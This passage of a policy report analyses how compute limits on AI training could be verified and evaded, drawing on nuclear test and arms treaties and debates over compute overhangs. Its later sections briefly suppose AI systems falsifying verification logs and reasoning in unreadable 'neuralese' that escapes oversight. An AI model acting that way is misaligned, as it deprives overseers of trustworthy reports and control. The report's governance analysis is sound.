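The same missing chips would be a more immediate problem for a per-run limit. At 40% of top speed, 30,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in under a day and 10^26 in a little over three months. Finding 98.5% of chips may therefore be enough to enforce an aggregate limit, but it cannot rule out a forbidden training run.

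### Checking what the chips did

To verify a per-run limit, inspectors who have found the chips must also check what the chips were used for. They can start with the company's logs, which record the chips, hours, code and data used for each job. To test whether a training log is accurate, they could take a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches would take much less compute than repeating the whole run.

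But this gives inspectors access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival countries could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive checks. Some recent chips also support confidential computing, which lets two parties review a program, run it on private inputs and see only the result. The Board doubts that this is secure against every method a government could use.

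Technicians could add tamper-detecting meters to existing data centres to measure how much energy the chips use and how much data they exchange. Training a large model usually involves heavy, regular communication between chips, so these measurements can help distinguish training from other work, but they can't show which calculation the chips performed.

Future chips could have verification built in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, concludes that governments could verify AI work in data centres within a few years using purpose-built hardware. Some experts who advised the UN Board expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought verification between rival states was impossible. Rodriguez and Cox expect verification hardware to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, so price may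 be a smaller obstacle than whether the hardware works.

These tools are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can verify that a chip has no power much more easily than what it is computing. Barnett considers a shutdown a last resort because it would also stop data centres from serving customers.

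Better tools would let data centres keep operating. The engineering company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives the example of proving that chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. Such proof would help enforce a ban on training but would not stop research by AI agents, which are also finished models.

### One divided job or many small ones

Suppose the example developer uses all its chips for 100 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each lasting about four minutes. The jobs could be 100 separate experiments or consecutive parts of one run of 10^24 FLOP. Either way, the chips may run the same code, draw the same power and work for the same number of hours.

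When a training run is divided into several jobs, each job starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A log could include a digital fingerprint of the parameters at the start and end of every job, so inspectors could look for matches. But honest researchers also reuse parameters, for example when they test 100 ways of improving the same model. Inspectors would have to reconstruct how each model developed before they could add up the compute used to train it. Fingerprints also might not reveal when one model influences another only through the data it generates, because their parameters need not match.

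The number of jobs makes it harder to detect a training run that has been split into parts. If the developer used all its compute for jobs of 10^22 FLOP, it could run about 345 a day. Inspectors could randomly sample the traffic between clusters to look for connected jobs, but they would miss parts that the developer ran one after another on the same cluster.

Under a cap on total FLOP, inspectors don't need to determine whether separate jobs are part of the same training run, because 100 jobs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 10^24 either way. They can calculate an upper bound on the total without seeing any of the work, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time since the last count. A more precise estimate requires records of how heavily the company used the chips, but not of what it used them for.

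A higher threshold makes a per-run limit easier to verify because fewer runs reach it, but this also leaves more research unrestricted. The example developer could do only about 12 runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each. That is few enough for governments to use a system that the UN Board describes, in which developers report a planned run and the cloud company confirms the report before providing the chips.

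### Checking the purpose of the work

An R&D allocation cap requires inspectors to know why a company ran a computation. In their November 2026 proposal, Dean and Larsen describe a four-step process for checking this.

First, the company keeps the usage log described in the previous section. The entry for each research job also links to its code, its data and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For work that serves customers, the log records the model, the amount of text it processed and whether the results are used for training. When employees use AI agents internally, the log also links to any research jobs the agents launch.

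AI systems and people then decide whether the work is capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable in any way, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI agents to help with either.

The company then publishes the totals, its methods, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not classify as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in this category actually went to capabilities research, the chance of at least one misclassified project appearing in the sample would be

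1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 2% was misclassified, the chance would fall to 45%. Repeated disclosures would raise it, but readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's description.

In the last step, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements.

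Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. This is a forecast for a proposed system, and they say they are not very confident in any of its details.

An error of 6% could still be large compared with a strict cap. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a developer with 100,000 H100s and a 10% cap could report using 10,000 chips for capabilities research while actually using 16,000, or 60% more than the cap allows. With a 50% cap, the same error would let the developer exceed the cap by only 12%. If the error instead means 6% of the research compute, the developer with the 10% cap could hide only 600 chips.

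Problems with classification may be harder to fix than problems with logging. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that capabilities research has no precise definition. A program that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can make the model safer, but it can also select better training data. A test for dangerous hacking skills can also be used to teach them. Inspectors could repeat either computation exactly and still not know how the company would use the result.

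Counting all research that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research makes the cap harder to evade, but it also uses up the allowance on safety research. A narrower definition protects safety research but gives companies more room to relabel their work. They may do so without intending to deceive anyone, since researchers can believe their project is mainly about safety. Dean and Larsen argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside the cap cannot greatly improve capabilities. Auditors would have to judge whether it could before they knew what the research would discover.

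A cap on all the chips a company controls avoids these judgments.

### Clusters too small to monitor

Every form of verification leaves some chips unmonitored, if only because nobody can inspect every small cluster. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms will make these clusters more dangerous. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers may be able to train one on an unmonitored cluster, or at a monitored site while staying below the per-run limit.

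Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Training it in a year would take about 7,900 H100s running at 40% of top speed. The table shows how long it would be before smaller clusters could train such a model in a year, using the low and high ends of Barnett's range for algorithmic progress and a value in between.

| Algorithmic progress | 770 H100s (one megawatt) | 16 H100s | One H100 |
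|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 5.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 times a year | 1.0 year | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times a year | 0.6 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The rate of progress in the bottom row is probably too fast for a world without new leading models to copy, and a single chip might not have enough memory for the training. But even at threefold progress, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement could train the model in less than six years. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

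This weakens an aggregate limit too. A regulator that counts only holdings above 1,000 chips has to lower that threshold to 100, then to 10, and each step brings in many more owners. Finding 98.5% of all chips would also offer less protection if the missing 1.5% could train many dangerous models instead of one.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by lowering the number of chips people can hold without inspection. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer to catch developers who train one model across many small clusters, although skilled developers might be able to hide these patterns. Intelligence agencies could also search for secret projects. All of these measures make verification more intrusive.

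Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research, but those restrictions are also hard to verify. Governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which may be practical while relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Interviews would reveal much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

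## What happened when nuclear tests and warheads were limited separately?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear tests in one set of treaties and nuclear forces in another. A cap on the size of each test resembles a per-run limit on AI training, and a cap on missiles or warheads resembles an aggregate limit on chips. Both countries kept designing new warheads under the test cap, and they put more warheads on each missile under the first limits on their forces.

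### A cap on each explosion

A 1963 treaty confined American, Soviet and British tests to underground sites. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, notes that governments kept testing underground to develop new weapons. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The treaty required each country to keep the number of tests "to a minimum" but set no figure.

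*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Soviet recollection of the talks, says that negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and left the threshold blank for Nixon and Brezhnev, who settled it at their Moscow summit. Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a graded allowance of roughly one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. A similar rule for AI would permit a few large training runs and a larger number of small ones, so it would partly limit total compute.

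The cap took effect on March 31, 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. The United States carried out several tests well above 150 kilotons in the three months before that date. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but both governments said they would observe the cap in the meantime, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

### When two explosions are one test

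A cap on each test needs a definition of a test, just as a per-run limit needs a definition of a run. The protocol that replaced the treaty's 1974 protocol treats several explosions at a test site as one test, and combines their yields, if they occur within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. If two separate tests are less than two seconds apart and both have planned yields above 35 kilotons, the two governments must first agree on how to verify them.

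This table applies the rules to two explosions of 100 kilotons each.

| Distance apart | Time apart | Counted as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.05 seconds | One test of 200 kilotons | Forbidden |
| 1 km | 1 second | Two tests of 100 kilotons | Allowed if both sides agree on verification |
| 10 km | None | Two tests of 100 kilotons | Allowed if both sides agree on verification |
| 1 km | 3 seconds | Two tests of 100 kilotons | Allowed |

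The rules presumably target explosions that a distant instrument could record as a single explosion. They don't depend on what the designers learn, so a laboratory could test a design, change it and test it again a week later without adding the two yields together. Regulators who count cumulative compute go further by adding up training sessions that contribute to the same model, even if they are months apart.

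The 1974 treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal. Countries could easily have used this exemption to get around the cap, since an explosion that moves earth can also test a weapon. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) therefore applied the same 150-kiloton cap to each peaceful explosion. It also limited the total yield of a group of explosions to 1,500 kilotons and, if the total exceeded 150 kilotons, required that the other country be able to identify every explosion and measure its yield. Explosions form a group if each follows the previous one within five seconds and a chain of straight lines, none longer than 40 kilometres, connects all the sites.

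Ten explosions of 150 kilotons could therefore form one legal group, spread over as much as 360 kilometres and 45 seconds. An eleventh would break the group limit unless it came more than five seconds after the tenth and so counted separately. The treaty's aggregate limit thus applied only to explosions set off within seconds of each other, and there was no limit on the total for a year.

Verification became stricter as the group of explosions got larger. According to a U.S. State Department document, a country could hide an extra explosion more easily in a group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons than in a smaller one. Observers of these larger groups could therefore set up their own network of seismometers nearby.

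### Warhead development under the cap

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than 200 further tests before their last ones, in September 1992 and October 1990 respectively. The Soviet count includes peaceful explosions. Over the decade after the cap took effect, the Soviet stockpile roughly doubled to about 40,000 warheads, while the American one shrank slightly to about 23,000. The treaty did not limit production, so a country with a working design could build as many warheads as it wanted.

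Designers even developed warheads that were too powerful to test at full yield. The American W88, which entered service on submarines around 1990, has an estimated yield of more than 450 kilotons, three times the cap. Its designers could test it only at reduced yield and had to calculate how the complete weapon would behave. They also had data from much larger tests before 1976, as AI developers under a per-run limit would have results from earlier large runs.

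Better accuracy meanwhile made large yields less necessary. Analysts often measure a warhead's ability to destroy a missile silo with the formula

K = Y^(2/3)/d²

where Y is the yield and d is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving d makes K four times as large, which would otherwise take eight times the yield. A 150-kiloton warhead that misses by 150 metres is therefore about as dangerous to a silo as a 1,200-kiloton warhead that misses by 300 metres. Algorithmic progress would have a similar effect under a per-run limit.

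Scher and colleagues think the cap hindered work on larger "city buster" warheads at least somewhat. This is plausible for designs of several megatons, which are hard to extrapolate from a test of 150 kilotons. But more accurate missiles had already reduced the demand for such weapons, so it is hard to say how much the cap contributed.

### Measuring yield from a distance

Under the 1974 treaty, each country checked the other with its own equipment, which for underground tests mainly meant seismographs far from the test site. A seismograph records the strength of the waves that reach it, and analysts have to work out the yield from that. A typical formula is

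m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the local geology. The rock under Nevada, where the United States tested, absorbs more of the waves than the rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. The same explosion therefore looks larger at Semipalatinsk. Suppose a is 4.0 for Nevada and 4.35 for Semipalatinsk. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 5.98. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at 440 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had badly broken the treaty.

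The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, which many seismologists attributed to this kind of error. Meanwhile, the treaty remained stalled in the US Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by arms control specialists. In 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. The success of these Joint Verification Experiments led to ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017).

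The new protocol made such access routine. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the cap, the other country could place sensors in a nearby hole to time the shock wave as it moved through the rock, and could record the test at seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site. If a country did fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could measure two of its largest tests anyway, partly to improve remote estimates.

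The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either could ask for consultations, according to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. A per-run limit would probably need a smaller margin for error, since developers can calculate a run's FLOP quite accurately in advance. But a training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which seismographs on other continents can detect.

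### Counting launchers, warheads and bombers

The first limits on nuclear forces applied to launchers, such as missile silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites and other intelligence could track them. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles, apart from some regulated additions on submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

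The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could hit different targets, so 550 silos held 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The Soviet SS-18, deployed a few years later, could carry up to ten. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s under the launcher freeze. This trend began before SALT I, with the first Minuteman IIIs entering service in 1970, but the agreement left extra warheads as an obvious way to add firepower.

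A simple count of AI chips would ignore differences in their performance, which is why proposals use H100-equivalents. But H100-equivalents do not account for better algorithms, just as warhead counts do not account for accuracy.

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 counted warheads. Scher and colleagues report that each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. To make the count easier to verify, the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile.

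Bombers counted for fewer warheads than they could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads each, although they could carry up to 20. One reason for these low counts was that bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack. An AI agreement could similarly count chips at less than their full speed if the owner could prove that they were used only to serve customers.

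New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads on each deployed missile but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. It did not count warheads in storage. A country with 1,490 warheads on deployed missiles and 60 deployed bombers would have been at the treaty's cap of 1,550. If each bomber could carry 16 weapons, the country could have delivered 2,450.

Even with these gaps, limits on forces accompanied large reductions. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Much of this was due to the end of the Cold War, which made governments willing to sign the treaties and led them to retire weapons that no treaty covered. In ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, credits the treaty's limits with restraining Russia's deployed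 forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both countries said they would keep to the limits, and the United States never accused Russia of exceeding them.

### Since New START expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no binding treaty has limited American or Russian strategic forces since. Before it expired, Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) noted that the two countries would have neither binding limits nor talks on new ones for the first time since the early 1970s. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

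Stored warheads have become important. The US undersecretary of state for arms control said in February that the United States could use its "non-deployed nuclear capacity" if the president ordered it. Balzer (2026) argues in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to put more warheads on its missiles. Gottemoeller warned senators that Russia might be able to do this faster than the United States.

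China was never part of these treaties. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads and is producing more. In November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it also included no timetable.

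That morning, President Trump said China would stop its build-up only if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Negotiators would face a similar dispute over a limit on total compute, because there is little reason for a country with fewer chips to accept a freeze at present levels, or for one with more to accept equal caps.

### A ban on all tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The Russian newspaper article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reports 179 ratifications, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified countries have all ratified it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing. The major nuclear powers have nevertheless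 observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, which is under strain because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

With a limit of zero, nobody has to measure yields near a threshold or decide which explosions belong together. The moratorium also appears to have affected warhead design more than the 150-kiloton cap did. American laboratories turned from developing new warheads to maintaining old ones. Vedomosti's *США создают новую ядерную боеголовку впервые за 40 лет* (June 2026) reported that the United States would develop its first new warhead in 40 years. Demand for new designs also fell after the Cold War, so the moratorium is only part of the explanation. The moratorium has not stopped China from building more warheads.

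The laboratories replaced explosive tests with supercomputer simulations, laser experiments and subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the US Department of Energy still tests weapons constantly in these other ways. Scientists can check their simulations against records of more than 1,000 American explosions. China carried out only 45, so it has much less data. A per-run limit could give a similar advantage to AI developers that had already done many large runs, because they would know better how far to trust forecasts from small ones.

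OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance, made from smaller training runs, suggest that AI researchers could replace large tests more easily than nuclear weapons scientists could. A small training run goes through the same process as a large one, while a subcritical experiment leaves out the nuclear explosion.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for their limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. For setting limits below existing levels, they cite START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap warships. The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is modeled instead on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield proposes that a similar agency inspect AI development and that only countries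 with approved regulation be allowed to import advanced chips.

A per-run limit would be stricter than a cap on nuclear tests in one way. A nuclear test shows only that a design works, and a factory can then produce the weapon, sometimes at a larger yield than anyone has tested. A training run produces the model itself, so a developer that cannot do the run cannot have the model. Scher and colleagues add that a limit reduces the risk of accidentally creating a model with dangerous abilities, though they acknowledge that this benefit has no nuclear parallel.

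In its effect on research, the test cap is a much closer match to a limit on single training runs. Weapons designers could do as many permitted tests as they liked and use the results to design weapons they could not test in full. AI developers could do the same with small runs. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their limit with restrictions on research and on unmonitored chips. Their draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have fast enough connections, and it forbids owners from rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring. Like the two-kilometre circle for nuclear tests, this definition depends on physical connections, so it would not count separate experiments as one just because the same researcher used all the results.

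The treaties on nuclear forces provide much weaker evidence about an aggregate limit on compute, because countries don't use their existing warheads to develop new ones. A country that dismantles half its arsenal can develop its next weapon as quickly as before, whereas an AI developer that loses half its chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems that do research. The nuclear equivalent of an aggregate limit would have been a cap on the number of tests per year or on the resources of weapons laboratories. Apart from the complete test ban, none of these treaties set such a cap, so the nuclear record cannot show how much an aggregate limit would slow research.

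Chips also have civilian uses, so a deep cut would affect hospitals, businesses and ordinary users, whereas governments could destroy thousands of warheads without depriving anyone of a service. Negotiators faced a small version of this problem with peaceful nuclear explosions. They solved it by applying the same cap whatever the purpose, so that nobody could gain by labeling a weapon test as canal excavation. An R&D allocation cap creates a similar incentive to relabel research, which a cap on all chips would remove. But a cap on all chips would disrupt civilian life far more than the cap on explosions did, because hardly anyone depended on peaceful nuclear explosions.

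Nuclear power is a better parallel for civilian use. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, including power plants that keep generating electricity. Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield warns that the case for these institutions weakens if algorithms or distributed training improve substantially.

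*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds some reason for optimism about verification, at least for AI development that needs a great deal of compute. For each of three types of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems had serious ones. The dispute over Soviet yields similarly eased once the two superpowers measured each other's tests on site. This suggests that governments should agree on access before a compute limit takes effect. Those measurements came 14 years after the superpowers' treaty. If AI algorithms improved threefold a year for that long, the compute needed for a given model would fall by a factor of nearly five million.

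## Does either limit store up a faster advance for later?

A limit on compute can leave developers with chips or methods that they could put to use quickly if the limit ended. Researchers call this an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay about caps on training compute, gives two conditions for an overhang to cause rapid progress later. Either the limit has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. Catching up is easier under a per-run limit than under a cap on the world's chips, because companies can keep buying chips and improving their algorithms while the per-run limit lasts.

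### What each design leaves unused

Suppose the example developer with 100,000 H100s spends three years under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. Each year, it doubles its number of chips and its algorithms become three times as efficient. By the end, it has enough chips for a three-month run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 2,500 times the limit. Its algorithms are 27 times as efficient as at the start, but it has only been able to use them in small models. If the limit ended overnight, the developer could have a far more capable model within months.

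A cap of 10,000 H100s would leave much less unused, because the developer could apply each better algorithm immediately, in runs as large as its chips allowed. After the cap ended, the developer would need more chips, and how long it took to get them would depend on whom the cap had covered. If it had covered only a few developers, other companies would have plenty of chips to rent out, and a developer can rent large amounts of compute within months. If governments had limited the whole world's stock, somebody would first have to make the chips and build data centres for them.

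Under an R&D allocation cap, the developer keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers, but could switch them back to research within days or weeks. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so lifting a 15% cap would let the compute for that research grow 4.3-fold. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

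| Limit | Unused chips | Unused algorithms | Main delay after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per run | Many available for large runs | Many, in large models | A large training run |
| Chips held by a few developers | Few of their own, many elsewhere | Few | Renting chips |
| Chips in the whole world | Few | Few | Making chips and building data centres |
| R&D share | Many, serving customers | Few | Moving chips back to research |

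*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) compared overhangs across a different set of policies in December. A cap on models' capabilities, such as OpenAI's suggested limit on how well they predict text, leaves unused algorithms. Moving compute away from research leaves unused compute. A deployment lag, which makes a company wait before it uses a new model, leaves unused capability because the better model already exists.

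These overhangs also differ in how easily they spread. Larsen and colleagues point out that other developers could steal unused algorithms or learn them through leaks, and advance faster even while the original company keeps to the limit. Stockpiled chips don't create this problem, because leaked information about a chip isn't enough to reproduce it.

### Plan A's growing stock of chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let both chips and algorithms build up. From about 2030, the United States and China would prevent AI systems from rapidly improving AI software, but the world's compute would keep growing. Companies could still research new algorithms if they published them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

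Tom Davidson objects to this combination in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the agreement broke down, a country could run an intelligence explosion on all the chips built since 2030 and immediately adopt every algorithm the consortium had banned. Many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try, and some could be tempted to go first for fear that another might try in secret.

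Davidson estimates that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would then be 25 times (5²) faster than one in 2030, and an explosion after a breakdown in 2040 would be 625 times (5⁴) faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

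The growth figures are consistent with the scenario's assumptions. Its compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year until the end of 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year after that. Three years at the faster rate gives 10^2.1, or 126-fold, by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six at 0.2 bring the total to 10^4, or 10,000-fold, by the start of 2040. The result depends heavily on the later growth rate. At 0.1 a year, compute grows about 2,500-fold in total and the explosion is some 240 times faster, while at 0.3 compute grows 40,000-fold and the explosion is about 1,600 times faster.

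The five-times estimate is harder to check. It implies that speed grows as compute to the power of 0.7. The earlier Cobb-Douglas examples gave factors of 5.6 if extra chips also run more AI researchers and 3.2 if they go only to experiments. The next table shows how much difference the choice of factor makes.

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Length of a one-year explosion after 100-fold growth | Length after 10,000-fold growth |
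|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 5.6 | 12 days | 9 hours |

All three rows assume that the same relationship holds across four orders of magnitude, which nobody has tested. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that some steps take time however much compute a developer has. If researchers have to wait a week to see the result of an attempt, more chips won't give them the result sooner.

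Even a few such waits would limit how much compute could shorten the explosion. Suppose they make up 5% of the original year, or about 18 days, and compute speeds up everything else. The explosion would then take 32 days instead of 15 with a 25-fold speed-up, and about 19 days instead of 14 hours with a 625-fold speed-up. This makes Davidson's figure for 2040 much less plausible than the one for 2033, although even a month-long explosion would leave governments very little time to respond.

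Extra chips could also allow an explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, for example, 100 times as many chips would raise the maximum speed of research from four times today's to 400 times. Davidson considers this the worst case for Plan A, because the agreement would have created a new danger. But if an explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have been fatal, making a later one faster would add little risk.

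### Destroying the new chips

The scenario also treats the extra compute as dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the chips that the other has added since the agreement, through remote shutdown codes and by placing new data centres in third countries. If this worked, a breakdown of the agreement would return both sides to roughly the compute they had before it.

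Davidson doubts that it would work quickly enough. An explosion might be over before anyone detected it, or the country responsible might copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres. To help with detection, Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments can watch continuously. With monthly inspections, a cheating developer would have a month to work unobserved. But public logs would help only if they were complete, and Davidson expects AI systems could search for ways to falsify the verification.

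Davidson worries even more that governments would choose not to destroy the chips. A country that attacked its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, at enormous cost to its economy. It would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, or the rival could rebuild quickly. China would have another reason to hesitate, because in the scenario it has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves that would survive.

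Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be, since governments would otherwise threaten each other's data centres over minor disputes. He also accepts that governments might hesitate when it mattered. For example, a new American president might let companies proceed after some real progress in safety research, and other governments might consider the danger too uncertain to justify wrecking their economies. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

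This reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his team worries most about regulators making bad decisions. The threat of destruction might deter an obvious attempt to seize power but fail to stop a project that most governments wrongly believed was safe. Davidson suggests giving reliable AI systems authority to destroy the data centres without human approval, which would remove human hesitation but make any error by those systems extremely damaging.

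### Freezing hardware and advancing software slowly

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the construction of new chips and factories and let software improve slowly. If this approach later broke down, developers would have roughly the chips they had in 2030, and building more would take time. Even if their compute grew fivefold in the first year, as in the early years of Plan A, the five-times estimate implies that research would be only about three times faster by the end of that year. Under Plan A, a breakdown in 2033 would make research 25 times faster at once.

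A hardware freeze alone would not make AI safe, since the chips of 2030 would be enough for the one-year explosion in Davidson's example. Governments would still have to slow software progress, and if they did this by keeping chips away from research or banning some algorithms, they would create another, smaller overhang.

How far software can advance on fixed hardware is also uncertain. A freeze would stop progress in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but that model rules out the software-driven explosion that worries Davidson.

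One of the two main drawbacks Davidson acknowledges is that better algorithms can leak to secret projects, whereas large numbers of chips cannot. He suggests tightening security and favoring algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute. Developers could also design software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on a secret project's chips.

The other drawback is that capability gained through software may be harder to oversee. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that write out their reasoning in words, but a shortage gives them more reason to adopt "neuralese", a more efficient kind of reasoning in which a model passes itself strings of numbers that people cannot read. Davidson replies that developers will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe, and could do so with help from weaker models that people can understand.

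Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable" but still prefers growth in hardware for several reasons. He argues that governments can shut down data centres but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new methods cause more of the danger than larger versions of familiar ones, because the techniques that kept earlier models under control can fail when the method changes. He adds that a growing supply of chips would support more economic growth.

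Developers could also use spare compute to cover what Kokotajlo calls safety taxes. If a safer kind of model needs ten times as much compute, and compute is growing, he expects developers to make up the difference in a year or two. That is right for the early years of Plan A, when compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, but at the later rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year it would take five years. If hardware were frozen, developers would have to make up the difference with more efficient software or accept much slower progress.

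Both sides appeal to reversibility. Davidson argues that governments should let software advance before hardware because they can always permit more chips later, while owners will fiercely resist the destruction of valuable data centres. Kokotajlo argues that they should let hardware advance first because they can destroy data centres but not knowledge. Davidson's order seems safer if governments are unlikely to destroy data centres, and Kokotajlo's if a secret project could use leaked algorithms on the chips it already has.

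### How complete the catch-up would be

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a limit ends. In the first, a developer jumps to the level it would have reached without the limit. In the second, it resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year limit delays all later progress by two years. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two.

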